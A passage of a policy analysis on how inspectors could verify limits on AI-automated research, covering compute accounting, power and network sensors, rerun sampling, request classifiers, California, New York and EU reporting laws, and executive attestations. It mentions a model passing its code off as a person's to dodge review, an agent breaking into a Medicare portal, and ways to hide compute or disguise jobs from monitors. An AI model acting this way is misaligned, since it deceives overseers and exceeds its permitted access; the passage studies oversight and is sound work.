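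Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, though half or twice that would also be plausible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the total for all the released models at about $500 million, or roughly 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

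The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, where final training runs accounted for 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of R&D compute spending. An inspector who examined only final runs would therefore miss most R&D computing.

Experiments account for a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending, because their chips sit idle more often, either between runs or while someone debugs a failed job. An inspector therefore needs to record chip-hours and operations separately.

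OpenAI's total R&D costs, including staff, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The newest breakdown of computing costs is for Anthropic, which published its accounts to sell shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving customers. After allowing for free use of Claude, the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

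That last figure combines the three activities an inspector would most want to separate. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. If Congress took up Amodei's idea of limiting computing power for AI research, the regulator would first have to write rules for dividing a shared pool.

### Balancing the account

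A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month, because each chip is available for 720 hours.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 72.0 |
| Serving customers | 19.0 |
| Final training runs | 5.0 |
| Experiments and data generation | 38.0 |
| Internal coding and research agents | 1.5 |
| Repairs, restarts and idle time | 6.5 |
| Unexplained remainder | 2.0 |

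The inspector starts with total computing capacity, because a developer that understates it can hide a project without falsifying any job records. If the developer rents its chips, the supplier has its own records. Anthropic gets its capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several other companies, each with its own bills and delivery dates. It also buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply, so a count on the first day of the month could understate the month's capacity.

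Some chips are hard to attribute to any one company. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. An inspector could reasonably exclude these chips after confirming with the cloud company that the developer can't reassign them.

Outside estimates provide a rough check on the total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the estimates that Epoch AI now publishes for five large developers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion together. The company's prospectus later gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The estimate was therefore 7% too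 low. The same error applied to the capacity in the table would be 5 million chip-hours, more than twice the unexplained remainder. Estimates this accurate could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not a missing project the size of that remainder.

The next step is to account for the jobs run on the chips. The software that assigns jobs records how many chips each one used, when it started and finished, which account launched it, and its stated purpose. The purpose is the least reliable part of the record because it is filled in by whoever launches the job, which may be an AI agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists, among the shortcomings of its Mythos 5 model, a case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review.

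After subtracting the jobs and the idle time, the inspector in this example is left with 2 million chip-hours, or 2.8% of capacity. At the working speed assumed earlier for the Sanders-Casar bill, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the bill's threshold. If the same remainder appeared four months in a row, the total would be enough for a covered training run.

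A remainder of zero doesn't prove compliance either, because a developer can exaggerate how long its lawful jobs took. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in ordinary training. At those speeds, a job of 10²⁴ operations on the chips in their study would take between 800,000 and 1.9 million chip-hours. A developer that ran the job at 35% but reported 15% would have more than a million chip-hours left for other work. To catch this, an inspector needs an independent estimate of how fast the job should have run.

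### Power, network traffic and repeated samples

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), looks for checks that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. It divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer produced its declared models and outputs as it claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They also have to confirm that the declared uses account for all the known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden one.

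The authors propose six layers of evidence for these tasks. Security features in the chips could log what each chip does. Taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters could show how heavily the chips are being used. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The authors think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that using several would provide backup if one failed. But they expect violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Inspectors could start using the layers that rely on people much sooner.

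A power meter is most useful for checking idle time. In the table, about 9,000 chips are idle on average. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one draws 100. If those 9,000 chips were secretly working, they would add 5.4 megawatts to a load of about 65, which a meter would easily detect. A thousand secretly busy chips would add only 0.6 megawatts, or about 1%, and ordinary variation in the other jobs could hide that.

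Taps on the network traffic between chips would give inspectors more detail. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange their results after every step, while chips that serve separate copies of a finished model have much less to share. If a developer declares that 5,000 chips were answering customers, but the taps record regular bursts of data across all of them, the declaration is probably wrong. Inspectors could add some versions of the taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

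Inspectors can also repeat part of a job. An inspector randomly picks an interval between two saved copies of a model in training, loads the earlier copy, and runs the declared code on the declared data. The result should match the later copy. Differences in the order of calculations can change the result slightly, so the inspector must control for them or allow a margin of error. A developer might also design code and data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this trick as an unsolved problem.

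If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 samples give the inspector a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one in a thousand is false, the inspector needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance, and a computing cluster that both sides trust to rerun them on. Rerunning samples tests only the jobs that the developer listed, so the inspector still depends on the capacity figures and the sensors to find unlisted jobs.

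### What chip activity can and cannot distinguish

The same signals can help sort jobs by type. Scher suggests that a classifier could use power draw, memory traffic and the organisation that launched the job. Such a classifier could learn to tell training from inference. Training processes large batches of data at a steady rate and repeatedly updates the parameters. In inference, requests arrive unevenly, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for every token. Cloud companies already offer similar tools for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which is easier to detect because most of their customers have no reason to run anything like it.

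Scher gives no error rates for sorting AI jobs this way. Rates measured on ordinary jobs would be of limited use to an inspector, because nobody was trying to disguise those jobs. A developer under a ban could disguise a job by adding pointless network traffic or mixing it with another job on the same chips.

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify even when nobody is trying to hide it. The model produces many answers to practice problems, and software scores them and then uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the running time. A classifier that looked at only a few minutes of activity might mistake the job for inference that serves customers.

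A rule about AI research usually requires a finer distinction, between employees' use of a model and customers' use. An employee and a customer may send the same model the same request for a training script, and the chips will do nearly the same work for both. The account name distinguishes the two requests, but the developer creates the accounts, so an inspector can't rely on the name alone. The inspector also can't measure each activity's computing separately if research and customers share a pool of chips, as they do at Anthropic.

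Chip signals reveal little about why someone ran an experiment. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, OpenAI used most of the chips it had assigned to reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models to test safety and security improvements. The company knew this from its own records, but an outsider with only power readings would have seen reinforcement learning on a frontier model and not its purpose.

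The restrictions that followed on 7 August would also have barely changed those readings. As described earlier, Astra's allocation fell by 59.2% the next week, while other models took up most of the freed chips, increasing their allocation by 17.2%. These figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of the total beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%. The power readings would have looked much the same if OpenAI had ignored the restrictions and kept running Astra.

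### Monitoring what people ask models to do

To learn what inference is being used for, an inspector has to look at its content, for instance with the classifiers Scher proposes. Many companies already screen their traffic for other prohibited uses, so he thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. He expects it to be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the screening covers everything.

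Anthropic attempted something similar with its own customers. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that the model would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up distributed training and designing AI chips. Users would get no notice when this happened. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text that Willison reproduced.

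AI researchers objected strongly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned, and that Anthropic seemed to be protecting its market position. Within two days Anthropic apologised for the secrecy. It kept the limits but now tells users when it redirects a flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

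The 0.03% figure means that Anthropic expected to act on about three in every 10,000 requests. It doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of those three would really concern frontier development or how many such requests would get through. Anthropic said that the hidden version produced "very few false positives", but gave no rate for false positives or missed requests.

The figure is also low because few of Anthropic's customers build frontier models, so a classifier for that topic rarely has anything to flag. Inside a frontier developer, where people and agents discuss training pipelines all day, the same classifier might flag much of the research department's traffic, including all its lawful work. It would be useful for enforcing a total ban on the topic, but for Khanna's rule it could only select conversations for an inspector, who would then have to work out who made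 the decisions.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits also matters to inspectors. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time to get right, whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly. A user who sees each verdict can reword a request until it passes, or split it into pieces that look harmless. An inspector could withhold that feedback without repeating Anthropic's mistake, because a monitoring classifier only has to record a flag and can leave the answer unchanged. The developer's staff would know that they were being monitored, but not which conversations the classifier had flagged.

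### How little computing power research agents need

OpenAI's spending figures give an idea of how much computing power an inspector would be looking for. If a thousand researchers each spent the August median of roughly $600 a day, agent time would cost 1,000 × $600 × 365, or $219 million a year. That is about 2% of a $10 billion computing budget.

The true share could be higher or lower. The heaviest tenth of OpenAI's users each spent more than $7,000 a day, so the average must be well above the median. If 100 of the thousand researchers spend $7,000 a day and another 400 spend $600, the total is at least $343 million a year. But that total uses the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which are higher than the cost of the computing itself. Epoch AI considered a 50% margin on inference plausible for OpenAI in 2024, and Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving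 costs in early 2026. At margins of 50% to 85%, $343 million of agent time would cost $51 million to $172 million to supply, or 0.5% to 1.7% of the budget.

An amount that small could fit inside the unexplained remainder in the table. It is also a poor guide to how much agents control. If they design and launch most of the experiments, they direct the use of the 38 million chip-hours in the experiments row, although their own row is only 1.5 million. A regulator could halve a developer's research computing without reducing the agents' role in choosing what to run. The overall account would barely change if the developer stopped using agents altogether.

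### Small experiments and undeclared compute

Experiments can be small too. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. At the working speed used above, that takes about 700 chip-hours, so eight chips could finish in less than four days. At the rental prices in Epoch AI's estimate, this would cost between $1,000 and $2,100, which a researcher could pay personally. It would use 0.001% of the capacity in the table, far too little for any meter or audit to detect.

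A violator who wants a better frontier model will usually need much more computing power. Scher cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google describe ideas that work in small experiments but scale poorly. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final training runs, which it would have had little reason to do if small tests were enough. The comparison isn't exact, because that spending also paid for synthetic data and other work. Scher says it isn't publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

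Larger tests are easier to detect, but a single one may still go undetected. A test a thousand times the size of Barnett's figure would take about 700,000 chip-hours, roughly a third of the remainder in the table. Compute accounting is much better suited to catching a sustained programme, with tests of that size every month leading to a large training run.

A whole research programme can be small by a frontier developer's standards. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D computing in a year. Anthropic would spend nearly $18 billion a year on computing at its rate in the first half of 2026. A 1% error in the account of Anthropic's computing use could therefore hide a research effort the size of MiniMax's. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may save on experiments by learning from the leaders. A secret team inside a leading developer would have the same advantage, because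 it would know what its colleagues had already tried.

A violator could also use undeclared compute, meaning clusters that nobody has told the inspector about and whose chip-hours therefore don't appear in the account. The violator would have many chips to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the supply at the end of 2025. Most of the rest belongs to or serves other organisations, some of which rent chips out.

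A large undeclared cluster needs a building, a power supply and a seller of chips, any of which may leave traces. Baker and colleagues mention satellite images and public information as additional evidence. They limit their scheme to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors do not intrude on smaller activities, and a rental of eight chips falls far outside that limit. A regulator could require cloud companies to report rentals by a frontier developer, but a rental through a subsidiary, a contractor or an employee's own account might not appear under the developer's name.

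A violator that uses agents to do the research also has to decide where to run them. It could leave them on the declared servers and run only the experiments on another cluster. The request log would then contain instructions for experiments, and perhaps their results, with no matching jobs in the compute account. An inspector who compared the two could find the mismatch without knowing where the other cluster was.

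The other option is to copy the model to the undeclared chips. Scher notes that inference needs relatively few chips, so the cluster could still be small. But the parameters of a frontier model are a very large file, and a developer that guards them against theft should have a record of who copied them and where they went. The declared site has no record of what the agents do after the copy, so the inspector would have to rely on information from the owner of the other chips or from someone who knows about the project.

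## Laws that require developers to report internal use

An inspector can examine job logs and compute accounts only after a developer hands them over. California, New York and the European Union already require developers to report some information about risks from their most capable models, including some risks from internal use. Each law can help detect violations of the limits discussed here only if its reports would reveal that a developer is using a model to build that model's successor.

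### What California makes developers publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

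A company that doesn't release its best model is still a frontier developer under the Act, because the definition doesn't mention release. But internal use alone doesn't trigger the public report required for each new model. That report is due only when the company deploys the model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party.

Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Two of its ten required topics concern internal use. The developer has to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The Act doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could promise to review only models with more than 500 internal users, then skip the review for a new model that 40 researchers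 use to run thousands of agents.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only explain whether and how they handle the risks. A framework can show when a company plans to do a review, but not whether it did one last month or which model it reviewed.

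### The summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services

A second document is more likely to contain information about actual internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing.

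The Act doesn't require a summary to include any particular details, such as the model's name, the date staff began using it, the number of users or the tasks. The rules for reporting an accident are more specific. The form must cover the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. Because faster AI research is not one of these three, a developer whose agents run most of its experiments has to discuss that use only if its assessment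 connects it to one of them.

Only OES staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The Act lets OES and the attorney general share incident reports and reports from employees with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Even the incident reports may arrive with trade secrets blacked out, as CalMatters (2025) noted. From January 2027, OES must also write an annual report covering only incidents. Cal OES's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for confidential submissions but offers no template. No summary appears to have become public during the law's first year.

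An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of internal models. According to the committee's analysis, legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries to address opposition. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless amended.

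The same negotiations limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody died or was injured. The one category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting deadline would not have applied unless OpenAI had found such deception.

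### Reporting a risk and reporting an activity

SB 53 requires developers to report their judgement of a risk, whereas a duty to report an activity would require them to state what they did and when.

A developer might finish training a model on 1 March and set thousands of copies to work on the next model on 5 March. In its quarterly summary, it could truthfully write that it had assessed the internal use of its models, considered whether they might evade control and judged the risk to be low. The official reading the summary still wouldn't know that a new model existed. An activity report would give the two dates and the purpose of the use, which a regulator enforcing Amodei's waiting period could use to identify the breach.

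Facts are also easier to check than judgments. An auditor can compare a reported date, such as "5 March", with the log of requests to the model. A rating such as "low" is much harder to disprove, especially because SB 53 excuses a false statement that the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

Risk reports serve a purpose that activity reports can't. Four thousand agents repairing software tests may be less dangerous than ten agents choosing training methods, so a count of agents would be misleading. Writing a risk assessment also makes a company think about what its models could do. A careful developer would probably describe the work before assessing its dangers, so a good risk summary may reveal a lot about activity. Anthropic's public Risk Report estimated how far AI had accelerated the company's research. But SB 53 did not require Anthropic to include that estimate in its summaries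 to the state, and a company with something to hide could leave it out.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version copies California's thresholds and most of its wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The wording differs slightly in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

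The two states differ more in what happens after a developer files its reports.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule if the office agrees |
| Contents of a summary | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | No express provision | At the office's discretion |
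| Annual report | Incidents only, from 2027 | Incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to safety, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |

The New York office, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It must keep the summaries confidential, but its annual report could describe general patterns in how developers use their models internally. It can also make rules, and might use them to specify what a summary must contain. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the office's guidance so far sets quarterly deadlines.

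New York also requires large developers to register with a disclosure statement, which they must file by 1 January and renew at least every two years, or whenever ownership changes, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The statement covers office addresses, major shareholders and a contact person, according to *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law. DIGIT will therefore know which companies to question, but registration won't give it a list of their models.

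The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 came closer to passing the test. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required developers to publish their procedures for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through its "use to create another frontier model". The final text dropped this requirement. Even the original requirement concerned risk, so a developer could have published an excellent procedure for testing whether a model could help build another one without disclosing that its researchers were already using it that way.

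### Models that never reach the European market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Its definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a developer trained a model, used it only to build the next one and then deleted it, the Act would probably never apply to that model.

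Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, provides a counterargument. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the training data for a commercial successor is arguably essential to that product. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law and cannot override the definition.

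The Act is more useful for models that a developer intends to sell in Europe. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, contains the most relevant reporting requirement in any of these regimes. For each model with systemic risk, signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. An honest report would reveal whether the model was helping to build its successor. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers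 should consider when they assess risk.

This answer could still come too late, because the report isn't due until the model goes on sale. A developer that uses a model privately for six months might not describe that use until work on its successor is well under way. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be, so "We use this model to assist our research engineers" might be enough, even though it could describe either code completion or a fully autonomous research team. The Code is also voluntary, although a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's obligations.

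On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations with fines, and it issued information requests that month. It can ask for any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. For a released model, it could therefore ask when staff first used the model in research, which tasks they gave it and whether its output went into training a later model. The two American states' provisions on internal-use summaries give their reporting offices no equivalent right and let the developer decide what to mention.

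### Proposals to disclose internal models and their uses

Several proposals would shift American law from requiring developers to report risks towards requiring them to report activities. The most detailed set is in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute for Progress published on 6 August 2026. The paper responds to a call the month before from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D. Fist, Khan and colleagues consider their 23 recommendations low-regret, meaning worthwhile even if AI research accelerates less than many people fear.

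The institute's proposed thresholds for automated research depend on activity reports. If a company reports only that risk is low, a government can't tell whether the company has crossed a threshold for agent-run experiments. Other recommendations would provide information from outside the companies. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency that controls technology exports, to track sales of American chips, and it wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Sales records would help an inspector check the total capacity in a compute account, though they wouldn't show what anyone did with the chips.

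Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the blueprint in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal and no sophisticated instruments, and argued that proposals like these would help supply both. His support is notable because his own company would have to report the information, but he endorsed the general approach rather than any particular reporting form.

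A modest reform could build on the quarterly summaries. For every model above the compute threshold, released or not, the developer would report:

- a code name and the date training ended
- the date staff or agents first used the model
- the kinds of work it did, with research on later models as a separate category
- any later model that trained on its output
- the approximate computing power it used for each kind of work

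This would pass the test directly, and developers already hold much of the information. If there is a waiting period, the developer should report the date of first use within a few days rather than once a quarter.

California would probably need a new bill to add these items. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the Act covers. New York's office can recommend any change to the state's Act in its annual report, first due in 2028.

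A more radical option would be to require a developer to offer any model it uses internally to researchers at rival companies too. This would reduce the competitive advantage of keeping a strong research model private. It would also give a regulator a simple fact to check, namely whether the model staff use has the same parameters as the one outsiders receive. Rivals would have an interest in complaining if it didn't. But the developer could charge outsiders a prohibitive price or give them less computing power per request. Companies that had fallen behind would also probably catch up faster, so the rule could speed up AI progress at first.

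None of these duties would by itself expose a developer that was willing to lie. But they would make clear what developers must report, and if a developer hid something, its report would be false or incomplete, which an inspector could discover by comparing it with other records.

### Cost, vagueness and federal preemption

Reporting takes staff time, and the state laws already overlap. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points out that developers will face different incident deadlines in California and New York, while an Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 adds independent audits. An activity report should still cost these companies little. If it took ten people at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for the smallest company that could qualify as a large frontier developer. By comparison, OpenAI's search for past misconduct by its agents cost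 $5 million every ten days.

Vagueness is a more serious objection. Companies would dispute borderline work such as security fixes to training software, and a broad definition would cover almost everything a coding agent does inside a frontier developer. If companies then listed every model on the form as a research tool, the category would reveal little. The date of first use would still be informative, and a waiting period depends on that date. A rule about human control would need finer categories, perhaps based on Epoch AI's task list.

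The existing laws avoid the problem by letting each company decide what to write. Anthropic gave this flexibility as one reason for endorsing SB 53, along with the exemption for smaller companies. Flexible rules adapt better as research methods change, but they make it impossible to compare summaries from different companies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the Act a first step and argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

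That paper was part of a dispute over whether federal law should replace, or preempt, state AI laws. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Supporters of a single standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

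California and New York have partly addressed the complaint about duplication. Both states' laws let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, so a developer could follow one procedure. That option doesn't cover New York's internal-use summaries, and California's conditions for accepting a federal rule concern only incident reporting. If Congress adopted SB 53's wording as a national standard and barred states from going further, the gap between risk and activity would also apply nationwide.

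The November 2026 elections made that outcome less likely, but a stronger federal law would still be hard to pass. From January, a bill that cancelled the state laws without replacing them would need Democratic support. A bill requiring activity reports would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate. American regulators will therefore probably have to rely for most of 2027 on what developers choose to put in their summaries to California and New York.

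## Signed statements by executives and penalties for false ones

An attestation is a signed statement that a fact is true or that a company followed a rule, and the signer faces penalties for lying. It makes a particular person accountable, which a report filed only in the company's name does not. American law has required attestations about listed companies' accounts since 2002, and Scher uses that law as a model for AI research.

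### How executives certify financial reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after executives at the energy company Enron claimed not to have known that its accounts were false. Two sections of the Act require a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally sign certifications of its financial reports.

Section 302 covers every quarterly and annual report. Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* reproduces its opening clauses, which require the officers to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. The officers also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that bring accurate information to them. They must have designed these controls, evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and told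 the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by staff who help run the controls.

Section 906 adds a criminal offence. It requires the same two officers to certify, in a separate statement, that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's finances and business results. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet this standard faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. Courts usually read "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An officer who carelessly misses an error does not commit the offence in either form.

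Research on whether certification made accounts more accurate is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often changed their operations to improve reported profits, for example by cutting research spending. The Act changed many other rules at the same time, so the improvement in the accounts can't all be attributed to certification. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied a similar order that regulators issued to large companies in summer 2002 and found little sign that investors valued the certificates.

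Convictions under section 906 have been rare. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him. A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can often charge securities fraud instead, which carries a sentence of up to 25 years.

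The Act also has a penalty that doesn't depend on what the officers knew. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares. Courts have applied this to officers who had done nothing wrong themselves.

### What Anthropic told investors about Claude

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 956 million of them at $83 each, valuing it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). To sell the shares, Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

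According to Anthropic's prospectus, each version of Claude helps build the next, which the company calls "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in experiments, produces and processes training data, runs automated evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. It wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and it warns that third parties have not verified several of the company's operating metrics.

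Anthropic also valued its own use of Claude at the rates customers pay. That value first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports.

An amended prospectus of 2 November is more cautious about autonomy. According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic does not expect to be able to have Claude safely design and build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* adds that the same sentence in the prospectus refers to such use if and when it becomes technically possible.

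Eight days later the company began its roadshow, a series of presentations pitching its shares to investors. In the roadshow video, as Willison transcribed it with speech-recognition software, Anthropic describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed to train a model. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed to a quarter. The company predicts that Claude will find such multipliers "entirely by itself" as recursive self-improvement approaches.

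The prediction doesn't strictly contradict the amended prospectus. Claude could find a better training method on its own, and researchers could then study it and decide whether to use it. But more efficient training accounts for much of the improvement in each new model, so investors who saw only the video would probably expect much less human involvement than those who read the prospectus.

Anthropic also says in the video that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that this year its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". Because this claim is about past work, an inspector could test it now by reading the agents' transcripts and counting how often an engineer stepped in.

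### Liability for claims to investors

Sarbanes-Oxley certificates accompany periodic reports, so they did not cover the prospectus. Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief will sign their first certificates with the company's first quarterly or annual report after listing. Section 302 applies to the whole report, not only the accounts, so if the report repeats the 90% figure and that figure matters to investors, they will be certifying it too.

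For securities offerings, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over an untrue or misleading statement of material fact in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the executives who signed can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense. Section 12 extends liability to prospectuses and spoken sales pitches, unless the seller didn't know of the error and couldn't reasonably have discovered it. For ordinary statements after the offering, investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

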